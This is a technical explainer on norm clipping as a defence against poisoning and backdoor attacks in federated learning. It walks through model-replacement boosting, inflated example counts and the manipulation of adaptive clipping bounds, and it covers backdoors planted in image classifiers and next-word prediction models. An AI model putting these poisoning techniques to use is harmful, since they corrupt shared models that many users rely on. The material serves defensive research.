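# Norm clipping of client updates in federated learning: what it stops, how attackers evade it and what it costs

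## Federated averaging and the amplified update

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one shared model without handing over their data. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's numbers. The server averages these changes and adds the average to the shared model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank among the uses of federated learning. Because the data stays private, nobody checks how a client arrived at its changes. A malicious client can multiply its change by a large factor and take over the shared model in a single round. Norm clipping defends against this by scaling down any change whose norm, or overall size, exceeds a set limit before the server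 averages the changes.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard procedure, federated averaging. They had phones in mind, which upload slowly and volunteer only while plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, so they wanted each client to do a lot of training between uploads. A round runs like this:

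1. The server picks $n$ clients at random from the whole population and sends each of them the current global model $w$, a list of numbers (parameters) that may run to millions.
2. Client $k$ trains the model on its own data by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small corrections, each computed from a small batch of examples. It usually goes over its data several times, and it ends with a model $w_k$.
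3. The client returns its client update, the difference $d_k = w_k - w$.
4. The server takes a weighted mean of the updates, multiplies it by a server learning rate $\eta$ and adds the result to $w$.

In symbols, with $p_k$ for client $k$'s share of all the training examples that the round's clients hold:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k d_k$$

If every client holds the same amount of data, each $p_k$ is $1/n$. McMahan and colleagues averaged whole models instead of updates, which is equivalent when $\eta = 1$. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, 2019) and Shejwalkar and colleagues use the form with updates and a separate server rate.

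Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks works better when the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition networks trained on separate small samples. The averaged network did better on the full training set than either network alone when both had started from the same parameters, but it did badly when they had started from different random ones. Federated averaging meets this condition by restarting every client from the same $w$ in every round.

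The length of an update is usually measured by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on EMNIST, a dataset from 3,383 writers, treating each writer as one client and using 30 clients per round. In most rounds, at least nine in ten honest updates had a norm below 2.

### What the attacker wants, and what it controls

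Attackers on federated learning have two main goals. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor changes the model's output only on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves its ordinary accuracy high. For example, a photo classifier might label green cars as birds, or a phone keyboard might complete a certain sentence with a certain brand. Sun and colleagues point out that backdoors are harder to notice because the defender rarely knows in advance which inputs to test. Some papers also study attacks that aim only to misclassify a few particular images, and Shejwalkar and colleagues reserve the word "targeted" for these.

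In data poisoning, the attacker can alter only the client's training data, for instance by relabelling pictures, and the client then runs the prescribed training on that data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can send any update. Multiplying an update by 30 is model poisoning, and no change to the training data has the same effect.

A single-round attack has to succeed the one time the server picks a malicious client, while a repeated attack spreads over many rounds. Sun and colleagues model repeated attacks with either random sampling or a fixed frequency. Under random sampling, the number $m$ of malicious clients in a round varies by chance. Under a fixed frequency, one malicious client takes part every $1/(\alpha n)$ rounds, where $\alpha$ is the attacker's share of all clients and $n$ is the number of clients per round. With 30 clients per round, a share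 of 3.3% means one malicious client in every round, and 0.33% means one in every tenth round. The two models gave similar results in their experiments, with the fixed frequency slightly better for the attacker.

Many designs hide even the updates from the server, since an update can leak information about the data behind it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) notes that the server needs only two totals, one of the updates and one of the example counts. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes how the protocol hides each update. Every pair of clients agrees on two random vectors, called masks, that add up to zero, and each of the two adds one mask to its own update. A masked update looks like noise, but the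 masks cancel in the total. If up to a third of the clients drop out midway, a further step recovers their masks.

This protects malicious users as well as honest ones. If one of 30 updates is very large, the server might notice that the model has moved unusually far in one round, but it cannot tell which client was responsible.

### Replacing the model in one round

Averaging alone gives some protection. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model $w^*$ and submits the difference $w^* - w$ without scaling it up. With equal weights, the server multiplies that difference by $\eta/n$. At 30 clients and $\eta = 1$, the attacker's update therefore moves the global model one thirtieth of the way towards $w^*$, while the other 29 updates move it in other directions.

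Model replacement undoes the division in advance. Let the attacker be client 1 and ask which update $d_1$ would make the new global model equal to $w^*$:

$$w^* = w + \frac{\eta}{n}\Big(d_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n} d_k\Big)$$

Solving for $d_1$ gives

$$d_1 = \frac{n}{\eta}(w^* - w) - \sum_{k=2}^{n} d_k$$

The attacker cannot see the honest updates in the last sum, so it leaves them out and sends

$$d_1 = \frac{n}{\eta}(w^* - w)$$

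The multiplier $n/\eta$ is the boost factor. With this boost, the new global model is $w^*$ plus $\eta/n$ times the sum of the honest updates. Late in training the second term is small. The model already fits what the clients have in common, so each honest update mostly reflects the peculiarities of one client's data, and the updates largely cancel because they point in different directions.

If $n = 30$, $\eta = 1$ and the backdoored model is at a distance of 5 from the current one, the attacker sends an update of norm $30 \times 5 = 150$. The server divides it by 30, and the model moves the full distance of 5. Without the boost, it would have moved about 0.17. The 29 honest updates also push the model off target. If each has norm 2, which is on the high side for Sun and colleagues' digit task, they would push it by about 1.9 if they all pointed the same way. The push would be about 0.36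 if they were orthogonal, which is closer to what one expects of unrelated updates in a high-dimensional space.

When clients hold different amounts of data, the boost factor is $1/(\eta p_1)$, so a client with twice the average number of examples needs half the boost. If $m$ malicious clients are selected for the same round, each can send $1/m$ of the boosted update. In the example, three malicious clients would each send an update of norm 50, still 25 times the honest norm of 2.

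### The first experiments

The attack comes from Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, who tested it on two tasks. One was image classification on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, 10 of them in each round. The other was next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with 83,293 users as clients and 100 in each round. The boost factor was 100 in both. (On CIFAR-10 only 10 clients shared a round, but the server rate was 0.1 in the form used above; the paper scales the rate by the whole population and so gives different figures for it.)

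For the image task, the attacker targeted cars with features that already occur in the dataset: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) and a striped wall in the background (12). Only the attacker held these images, and it trained its model to label them as birds. It mixed 20 of them into each batch of 64 so that the model would still classify other images correctly. For the word task, the attacker wanted the model to finish a trigger sentence with a chosen word, as in "pasta from Astoria is delicious".

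In the single-round test, one malicious client took part in one round, and training continued for 95 more. Accuracy on the backdoor inputs immediately rose to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the main task did not suffer. Data poisoning without a boost failed to plant the backdoor. The striped-wall backdoor outlasted the green-car one, and a word backdoor built on a common phrase faded sooner than others, though even a poor one worked for more than 20 rounds. The authors guess that honest clients' data resemble some triggers more than others, so honest training overwrites those backdoors first.

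Attackers who controlled more clients could maintain the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, controlling 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. On Reddit, 0.01% of the clients, about 8 people, were enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many clients data poisoning would need to match this, with 400 in its introduction and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in its results section. By either figure, the boost reduced the number of clients needed by a factor of at least 50.

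Some backdoors need larger updates than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the updates for several versions of the pasta sentence at a boost of 80 and found norms from 26.7 to 89.5, with smaller norms for rare trigger phrases and common target words. Before boosting, these norms are only about 0.3 to 1.1, so the 5 in the worked example does not hold for every backdoor. The researchers also planted ten word-prediction backdoors at once, with at least 90% accuracy on each, but the norm grew with the number of backdoors.

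Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) independently developed a related attack, explicit boosting, in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. Their experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing and shoes, and had 10 clients, one of them malicious, all taking part in every round. The malicious client trained on a single picture of a sandal to make the model classify it as a sneaker, and multiplied the resulting update by 10, the inverse of its weight in the average. The global model's confidence in the wrong answer was 0.63 after the second round and 0.99 after the fourth, and the model still converged to good accuracy on everything else.

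Bhagoji and colleagues also compared their attack with data poisoning. An attacker who put 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal picture into its training data and sent the update unboosted had no success. Boosting that update did not solve the problem, because it also magnified everything the client had learned from its ordinary data and so damaged the global model. They therefore amplify only the malicious part of an update, whereas model replacement amplifies all of it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the sandal attack has to be repeated in every round or its effect fades, and that it changes the answer for only one picture, whereas their own attack covers a whole class of scenes. Both objections are fair, but the two attacks are much alike for a defence that measures only the length of an update.

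### What the attacker has to know, and when it strikes

To compute the boost factor exactly, the attacker needs the number of clients in the round, its own weight in the average and the server learning rate. The server already sends it $w$. The attacker also needs ordinary training data, or $w^*$ will do badly on the main task. Sun and colleagues let their attacker draw this data from the true distribution, but acknowledge that such data may be hard to obtain in practice.

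Knowing the exact scaling factor matters less than the formula suggests. On the word-prediction task, where the correct factor was 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy and that larger ones did not break the main task. An attacker who takes part in several rounds can raise the factor each time and check whether the backdoor has appeared.

Timing matters more. Early in training, honest updates are large and agree with one another because every client is training the model on the same common patterns. The remainder in the derivation is then not small, and later rounds overwrite whatever the attacker has planted. Bhagoji and colleagues call boosting whole updates ineffective before convergence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that it works in any round, but their own tests over 10,000 rounds support much of the criticism. Honest training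 soon erased backdoors planted in the very early rounds, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. A client cannot choose the round in which the server picks it, but developers often keep training a model after deployment, when every round is a late one.

Researchers disagree about how realistic model replacement is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, since it presumes a stronger attacker than the slower method of submitting backdoored updates round after round. The attacker does need full control of a client's software, but only on one device. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that compromising a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would mean controlling 250 million phones, which rules out many attacks in the literature but not model replacement.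 They also report that in 2022 plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that applications had implemented in practice, and plain averaging puts no limit on the length of an update.

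## How clipping limits an amplified update

Norm clipping limits the length of every update to a bound $C$. The server doesn't try to identify malicious clients, so it treats an honest update of norm 150 the same way as a malicious one of the same norm.

### The rule

Under clipping, client $k$'s update $d_k$ becomes

$$\bar d_k = \frac{d_k}{\max(1,\ \|d_k\|/C)}$$

If the norm of $d_k$ is at most $C$, the maximum is 1 and the update passes unchanged. If the norm is larger, the division brings it down to exactly $C$. Every entry shrinks by the same factor, so the update still points the same way. The server then averages as before, with equal weights for now:

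$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \bar d_k$$

In the earlier example of 30 clients with $\eta = 1$, setting $C = 3$ leaves honest updates of norm 2 unchanged. The attacker's update has norm 150, which is 50 times $C$, so the server divides each of its entries by 50. This moves the update to the nearest point of a ball of radius $C$, which is how TensorFlow's *tuning recommended aggregators*, a guide to Google's federated learning library, describes clipping.

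Sun and colleagues write the rule as a sum of the clipped updates, without dividing by $n$, but their numbers imply an average. With 30 clients per round, they convert a bound of 3 into a limit of 0.1 on the attacker's update before boosting, and 0.1 is 3 divided by 30.

### Clipping or rejecting

Norm rejection, in which the server discards any update longer than $C$, can look like a stronger defence than clipping. With $C = 3$, rejection removes an attacker's update of norm 150 entirely, while clipping scales it down to norm 3 and still includes it.

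Rejecting long updates limits an attacker no more than clipping them does once the attacker knows the bound. Sun and colleagues start from rejection and mention that the server could pick the threshold at random, but they then assume the attacker knows it. The attacker can therefore avoid rejection by shortening its update to norm $C$, as the server would do under clipping. Either way, a vector of norm $C$ in a direction the attacker chose enters the average. It seems prudent to assume that the attacker knows the bound, because in some systems every client has to know it.

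*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that combines clipping with rejection. Honest clients clip their own updates, and the server discards any update that still exceeds the bound. The server cannot clip the updates itself because secure aggregation hides each one from it, but it can reject an update if the sender fails to prove that its norm is within the bound.

The choice between clipping and rejection matters a good deal for honest clients that do not clip their own updates. With $C = 3$, an honest update of norm 4 keeps three quarters of its length under clipping but is discarded under rejection. The clients whose updates exceed the bound are probably not a random sample. A client with a lot of data takes more training steps, which tends to produce a larger update, and a client with unusual data has to move further from the global model to fit it. A tighter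 bound makes the problem worse. Lycklama and colleagues point out that a bound set at the median norm would discard half the updates and drastically slow training.

Rejection can also help an attacker who stays within the bound. If the server discards 15 of 30 updates and averages the rest, each remaining update, including the malicious one, counts for one fifteenth of the mean instead of one thirtieth.

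Rejection does make sense for corrupted updates. TensorFlow's *tff.learning.secure_aggregator*, a function in the same Google library, replaces extremely large values with zero to guard against corrupted data, and clips updates whose norm is moderately high. The direction of a corrupted update carries no information, so clipping it would still add error to the model, though less of it.

### How far the attacker can push

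The guarantee that clipping offers follows in a few lines. Client $k$ contributes $\frac{\eta}{n}\bar d_k$ to the new model, and the norm of $\bar d_k$ is at most $C$. One client can therefore push the model by at most

$$\frac{\eta C}{n}$$

in a round. If $m$ clients are malicious, the norm of their combined push cannot exceed the sum of the separate norms, so it is at most

$$\frac{\eta m C}{n}$$

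They reach this limit only if all of them send updates of full length in the same direction, which colluding clients can easily do. Now let malicious clients make up a share $\alpha$ of every round, so that $m = \alpha n$. The number of clients cancels out, and over $T$ rounds the attacker's pushes add up to at most

$$\eta\, \alpha\, C\, T$$

Larger rounds therefore give no extra protection if the attacker's share stays the same. When the server samples clients at random, $m$ varies from round to round, and the last formula bounds the expected total.

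In the example, the attacker sent an update of norm 150 to move the model a distance of 5. With $C = 3$, the clipped update moves the model by $3/30 = 0.1$, one fiftieth of that distance. Replacing the model now takes at least 50 rounds with a malicious client in every round, even if honest clients undo none of the progress. If a malicious client takes part only in every tenth round, replacement takes at least 500 rounds.

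Once the server clips updates, boosting by a factor of a million gives the attacker no more than boosting just enough to reach the bound. Clipping cuts the attacker's update from 75 times the length of an honest update of norm 2 to 1.5 times.

Attackers can compensate for the limit on each update's length by controlling more clients, as the factor $m$ in the second formula implies. *Power to the Clients* (2025) studies "dictator" clients, whose updates override all other clients' contributions to the model. Clipping stops a single dictator, but when dictators form a majority of the clients, their clipped updates still overpower the honest ones. No defence based on the length of individual updates could prevent this, because the malicious updates need not be longer than the others.

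The cumulative formula adds up only what the attacker puts into the model directly. It does not bound the distance between the attacked model and the one that honest clients would have trained by themselves, because after the first malicious update, honest clients start from a slightly different model and so send slightly different updates. One would usually expect these updates to pull the model back, at least where the honest clients' data cover the inputs under attack, but the derivation does not guarantee it.

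### Self-reported weights

So far every client has had the same weight. Standard federated averaging instead weights each client by its number of training examples, which the client reports and the server can't check. With this weighting, client 1 can push the model by up to $\eta\, p_1 C$, where $p_1$ is its share of all the examples that the round's clients report. Clipping limits the length of the update but not $p_1$, so client 1 can push the model further by reporting more examples than it has.

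Suppose 29 honest clients hold 100 examples each and the attacker claims to hold 1,000. The attacker's weight is then $1000/3900$, or 25.6%, instead of the 3.3% it would have with 100 examples. Its update of norm 3 moves the model by about 0.77 per round, so it covers the distance of 5 in seven rounds instead of 50. If it claims a million examples, its weight is 99.7% and it needs only two rounds.

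The false claim also reduces the honest clients' weight, so their updates interfere less with the attack. If the backdoored model $w^*$ is within a distance of 3 of the current model $w$, the attacker can send the difference $w^* - w$ without boosting it. Clipping leaves this update unchanged, and because it receives nearly all the weight, it moves the model almost exactly to $w^*$ in a single round. Clipping still guarantees that all clients together move the model by at most $\eta C$ per round, however the weights are distributed.

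*Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) showed that overstating the number of examples also defeats other defences. In its experiments, one model learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays and another to recognise digits, and a single attacker declared 10 million examples. The digit dataset has only 60,000 training images, so the attacker held more than 99% of the weight in that task. The model's accuracy quickly degraded with the ordinary mean and with two more robust alternatives, the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values. A weighted median offers no protection here, because a client with more than half of the weight determines its value.

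Newer defences have repeated the mistake of trusting the dataset sizes that clients report. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) found it in Multi-Metrics, a 2023 defence that filters out suspicious updates and then weights the rest by reported dataset size. A malicious client that gets through the filter can claim a huge dataset and replace the global model with its own.

Even a modest lie about data quantity can reduce accuracy. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had one client in a population of 100 report three times its real amount of data, with 10 clients per round. This lie alone reduced the accuracy of federated averaging on CIFAR-10 by 2.58%. They propose estimating each client's amount of data from how far its model moved, its learning rate and its average gradient, with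 a correction factor that a small additional network predicts. This check should catch a client that lies about one number. But the client supplies both the gradient and the factor, so the check may not catch one that fabricates everything it sends.

The simplest remedy is to ignore the counts and weight all clients equally, which restores the bound of $\eta C/n$. This has drawbacks when clients hold very different amounts of data. In Portnoy and colleagues' tests without attackers, ignoring the counts lowered accuracy, most of all with the median. Equal weighting also gives clients with little data disproportionate influence. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, examined attackers who train on 100 images but claim as many as the regular clients, who hold 2,500. With 8 such attackers among 20 clients, accuracy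 fell by 20% under two filtering defences, compared with 2% to 5% for attackers who flipped labels or reversed their updates. Equal weighting would give these attackers the same influence even if they reported their counts truthfully.

Portnoy and colleagues propose capping every reported count as a compromise. The server assumes that some fraction of clients are attackers, then picks the highest cap at which the largest clients making up that fraction hold no more than a chosen share of the total weight. In their tests, the top 10% of clients could hold at most 50% of the weight. Accuracy without attackers was on a par with full weighting, and the median and trimmed mean still performed well under attack. With clipping, however, a 50% share would let a tenth of the clients push the model by $\eta C/2$ per round if all clients take part. That is five times what equal weights would allow,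 so a lower cap would be better for a server that relies on clipping.

The server can also adjust the weight it gives each client during training. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tests this against clients that reverse their updates and report falsely low losses. The attackers' average weight fell from about 0.005 to below 0.0001, and the false reports delayed the drop by only a few rounds. A backdoor update that mostly matches the honest ones would probably be harder to single out than a reversed update, which works directly against training.

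By default, the secure aggregator in Google's library clips updates and takes their weighted mean, so anyone who relies on it for security should check where the weights come from.

### What the bound leaves open

Even with trustworthy weights, clipping limits only how far one update moves the model. The attacker still chooses the direction, and by choosing the same one every time it can move the model much further than the size of each update suggests. Fifty updates of size 0.1 in the same direction move the model a distance of 5, while fifty in unrelated directions would typically move it only about 0.7, because most of the movement cancels.

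The second gap is that clipping limits the size of each update but not how much a client's updates can add up to over many rounds. Fenaux and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one of which was malicious and scaled each of its updates to exactly the clipping bound. The attack success rate reached 90.49%, and accuracy on ordinary images was 87.93%.

The bound also applies to the model's parameters, whereas the attacker cares about its outputs. Let $f(w)$ be the log-odds that the model gives the attacker's answer on some input. For a small movement $v$ of the parameters,

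$$f(w + v) - f(w) \approx \nabla f(w) \cdot v \ \le\ \|\nabla f(w)\|\,\|v\|$$

Clipping keeps $\|v\|$ small but does not limit the gradient $\nabla f(w)$, which measures how sensitive the answer is to the parameters. If the gradient has norm 50, moving the parameters by 0.1 in the right direction raises the log-odds by about 5, which multiplies the odds of the attacker's answer by almost 150. Some backdoors also need much less than the distance of 5 in the running example. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction backdoors need a distance of 0.3 to 1.1, which an attacker moving 0.1 per round would cover in 3 to 11 rounds.

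Whether a single clipped update is harmless depends on whether a working backdoored model exists within a distance of $\eta C/n$ from the current one and whether the attacker can find it. We can't determine either from the algebra alone.

### A single-round test

Lycklama and colleagues tested this on two image tasks. In the first, a network classified handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, and the attacker wanted it to label sevens by 30 of those writers as ones. In the second, a network classified CIFAR-10 photographs divided among 100 clients, and the attacker reused Bagdasaryan and colleagues' green-car backdoor. Both networks were already partly trained, with starting accuracies of 88% and 80%. One malicious client attacked once, in the fifth round.

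| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per round | 30 | 40 |
| Malicious share of the round | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Server rate $\eta$ | 1 | 0.4 |
| Boost factor | 30 | 100 |
| Bound $C$ (L2 norm) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Largest push, $\eta C/n$ | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The boost factor $n/\eta$ is 100 rather than 40 for the photographs because the server moved the model only 40% of the way towards the clients' average in each round.

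Without a bound, the attacker planted the backdoor in that one round on both tasks, but with the bound it failed on both, even though it had three methods that take the bound into account. Projected gradient descent repeatedly shrinks the attacker's update during training so that it still fits the bound after boosting. Neurotoxin restricts the attack to parameters that honest clients rarely change, so that their training is less likely to erase the backdoor. Anticipate simulates the coming rounds, including the honest clients' training, and optimises the update so that the backdoor still works after them.

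Sun and colleagues had warned that projected gradient descent might not be the best single-round attack, since an attacker could try to construct the worst update within the bound directly. Two further methods make the result more convincing, but they do not prove that no stronger update exists within the bound.

The bounds in this experiment were not especially tight. In other tests on the same tasks, Lycklama and colleagues set the bound at 1.5 times the median norm of the clients' updates, which gave bounds of 0.24 to 0.86 for the digits and 1.96 to 2.81 for the photographs. The median norm was therefore at most about 0.6 for the digits and 1.9 for the photographs. The bound of 4.0 that stopped the attack on the digits was nearly seven times the highest median for that task. A single-round attack seems to depend so heavily on amplification that even a loose bound defeats it.

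The researchers also tested the median-based bound against single-round attacks with much rarer targets, such as sevens with a bar through the stem and aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours. Without a bound, the backdoor for barred sevens stayed in the model for at least 200 rounds, while the one for ordinary sevens almost vanished within a few. With the bound, the attacks on rare targets failed as well.

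The result comes from only two small image classifiers, so it may not generalize, and larger models might acquire a backdoor from a smaller change to their weights. Still, it agrees with the arithmetic, and it covers the attack with the fewest requirements, which needs only one compromised device to be selected by chance in one round.

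## Choosing the bound and enforcing it

A loose bound stopped the single-round attack, but the server must choose the bound more carefully when an attacker returns in every round. Lycklama and colleagues tested several fixed bounds against one malicious client that took part in every round and targeted common inputs, such as ordinary sevens. On the digits, a bound of 10 was too loose to stop the backdoor, while a bound of 1.0 stopped it with hardly any loss of accuracy. A bound of 0.1 slowed training because honest clients had to shrink their updates so much. For the photographs, the corresponding bounds were 30, 5 and 1.

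A good bound is close to the length of a typical honest update. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *FTA* that malicious updates are usually longer than honest ones, so a bound at the typical honest length mostly shortens the malicious ones. Such a bound is hard to choose because the typical length differs between tasks and changes during training.

### Why no single number works

A client's update is the sum of its local training steps, and in plain gradient descent each step is the learning rate times a gradient. The norm of the update is therefore at most the product of the learning rate, the number of steps and the largest gradient norm. A client that goes over its data five times instead of once will usually send a longer update. The gradients depend on the network, the loss function and the data.

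*Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) measured honest clients' update norms on six tasks with 100 clients per round. Each range in the table runs from the lowest 10th percentile to the highest 90th percentile recorded during training.

| Task | Client learning rate | Range of norms |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, autoencoder | 3.2 | 0.22–0.95 |
| EMNIST, character recognition | 0.032 | 0.28–0.85 |
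| Stack Overflow, next word | 0.18 | 0.30–1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 0.1 | 0.75–2.2 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 1.0 | 0.25–3.6 |
| Stack Overflow, logistic regression | 320 | 16–135 |

The highest value is about 600 times the lowest, so the paper overstates the spread when it describes it as four orders of magnitude. A bound of 3 would leave nearly every update in the first four tasks unchanged, but in the last task it would shrink at least nine in ten updates to less than a fifth of their length. The ranges for the two Stack Overflow tasks don't overlap, even though both tasks use the same data source.

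Honest updates also tend to shrink as the model converges, so a bound that fits early in training becomes too loose later. On Lycklama and colleagues' digit task, the highest value of the bound based on the median norm was 3.6 times the lowest. If the server had fixed the bound at the highest value, an attacker could have sent updates up to 3.6 times as long as the median-based bound allowed.

### Ways of setting the bound

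A fixed bound is the simplest option, and clients cannot manipulate it by misreporting their norms. But the server has to find a suitable value, which usually takes a trial run on clean data. In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) object to filtering defences that need precomputed thresholds because the trainer may have neither the clean data nor the resources for such a run. A server with some public data can instead train on it during federated learning and use the norm of its own update as a guide. This is one of two ways to set the bound in Lycklama and colleagues' system. It should work as long as the public data resemble the clients' data, which is hard to check when the clients' data are private.

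The alternative is to set the bound from the norms that clients report. The mean is a poor choice because a single client can raise it without limit. If 29 clients report a norm of 2 and an attacker reports 150, the mean is 6.9, but the median is still 2. Lycklama and colleagues use the median times a small multiplier, which leaves most honest updates unclipped. The multiplier needs tuning, though it should depend less on the model than a fixed bound does. In their tests, a multiplier of 1.5 stopped backdoors on common inputs without slowing training, but backdoor attacks had significant success at 15. Untargeted attacks only became effective at about 30.

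A trimmed mean of the norms, which drops a fixed share of the reports at each end and averages the rest, falls between the mean and the median. If the server trims 10% at each end and 20% of the clients report enormous norms, half of the false reports survive. They make up an eighth of the values in the average, so the attackers can raise the bound without limit. Trimming 25% at each end removes all the false reports. The remaining values run from the 31st to the 94th percentile of the honest norms, so the average is still skewed towards longer updates.

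Andrew and colleagues track a quantile of the norms from round to round instead of computing it afresh. Let $\gamma$ be the share of updates that should fit within the bound, and let $\bar b_t$ be the share that did fit in round $t$. The server then sets

$$C_{t+1} = C_t \, \exp\big(-\eta_C(\bar b_t - \gamma)\big)$$

where $\eta_C$ is a step size, 0.2 in their experiments. If more than a share $\gamma$ of the updates fit, the bound falls, and if fewer fit, it rises. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a bound of 3 that 27 of 30 updates satisfy, the next bound is $3e^{-0.08}$, or about 2.77.

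The rule comes from a loss function that is minimized at the desired quantile. For a client whose update has norm $X$, the loss at bound $C$ is $(1-\gamma)(C - X)$ if $X$ is within the bound and $\gamma(X - C)$ if it is not. Its slope in $C$, averaged over the round's clients, is $\bar b_t - \gamma$, so gradient descent would subtract $\eta_C(\bar b_t - \gamma)$ from the bound. Andrew and colleagues multiply instead, because subtraction is slow when the bound is far too small and can push a small bound below zero. They started every task with a bound of 0.1, which grows tenfold in about 25 rounds if every update exceeds it.

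This method suits secure aggregation because each client sends only one extra bit, recording whether its update was within the bound, and the server needs only the total. Andrew and colleagues add random noise to that total to protect privacy. With their settings, the measured share of updates within the bound is off by less than 0.1 about 95% of the time. On five of the six tasks, tracking the median worked about as well as the best fixed bound chosen in hindsight.

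They developed the method for differential privacy, a formal limit on what a model can reveal about any one client, and tested it without attackers. To achieve that limit, the server adds noise in proportion to $C$, so a loose bound reduces accuracy even if every client is honest. Recent work on adaptive bounds often has the same purpose. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) adjusts the bound using statistics of the update norms, and *An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (2026) adapts it separately for each round and each layer of the network. *PAC-DP* (2026) ties the bound to the privacy budget, which sets how much a model may reveal. Good results in these settings do not show how a bound behaves when clients lie about their norms.

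### How far attackers can move the bound

Lycklama and colleagues note that the median tolerates up to 50% malicious inputs, so the server need not verify the reported norms. The attackers can still shift it, however. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the round's clients report enormous norms. The median then lies above half of all reports, and all of that half come from honest clients, who make up only $1-\alpha$ of the total. It therefore falls at the

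$$\frac{0.5}{1-\alpha}$$

quantile of the honest norms. If the attackers report tiny norms instead, they supply $\alpha$ of the lower half themselves, and the median falls at the $(0.5-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ quantile. For any other target $\gamma$, replace 0.5 with $\gamma$ in both formulas. The table gives the percentile of the honest norms at which the bound ends up.

| Malicious share of the round | Median, high reports | Median, low reports | 80th percentile, high reports | 80th percentile, low reports |
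|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6 | 47.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |
| 10% | 55.6 | 44.4 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 75.0 |
| 40% | 83.3 | 16.7 | no limit | 66.7 |

If a server sets the bound at the 80th percentile of update norms to clip fewer honest updates, malicious clients can control the bound once they make up more than 20% of all clients. Setting the bound at 1.5 times the median can leave as many honest updates unclipped while tolerating far more attackers.

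How far a shift in percentile moves the bound depends on how widely the honest norms are spread. If they follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, high reports from 20% of the clients raise the median from 2 to about 2.16. Each malicious client can then push the model 8% further per round, which is a small gain for controlling a fifth of the clients. Low reports reduce the median to about 1.84. With a multiplier of 1.5, the bound then falls from 3 to 2.76 and clips about 6% of honest updates instead of 2%. The effect would be larger if the norms had a long tail.

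A more serious problem is that in a small round the malicious share can by chance be far higher than in the whole population. If at least half of the clients in a round are malicious, they can set the median as high as they like, and one round without an effective bound is enough for model replacement. When 20% of a large population is malicious, this happens about once in 4,300 rounds with 30 clients per round, but about once in 30 rounds with 10 clients. When only 5% is malicious, it happens about once in 16,000 rounds with 10 clients.

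The tracked quantile is much safer here. Attackers who always claim that their updates exceeded the bound eventually shift it to the same percentile as in the table. But each client sends only one bit, so even if every bit in a round is false, the bound rises by at most about 10.5% (a factor of $e^{0.1}$) when the target is the median. The privacy noise can add a few per cent. But the bound also falls by less than 10% per round, so it lags if honest norms drop suddenly. A server that computes the median afresh could get similar protection by limiting how much the bound may rise per round.

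### Bounding the length or the largest entry

The server can bound the L∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any entry in the update, instead of the L2 norm. An L2 bound of 3 allows an attacker to change one parameter by 3 and leave the others alone. A smaller L∞ bound $B$ prevents that change, but it allows the attacker to change every parameter by $B$ at once, which in a model with $D$ parameters gives an update with an L2 norm of $B\sqrt{D}$.

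Lycklama and colleagues found that L∞ bounds of 0.01 for the digits and 0.05 for the photographs stopped backdoors on common inputs without hurting accuracy or slowing training. The digit network has 44,426 parameters, so the bound of 0.01 allows an L2 norm of up to 2.1. The photograph network has about 273,000 parameters, so the bound of 0.05 allows an L2 norm of up to about 26, more than five times the L2 bound of 5 that worked on that task. The attack they tested evidently could not make good use of the extra length, but a better attack might.

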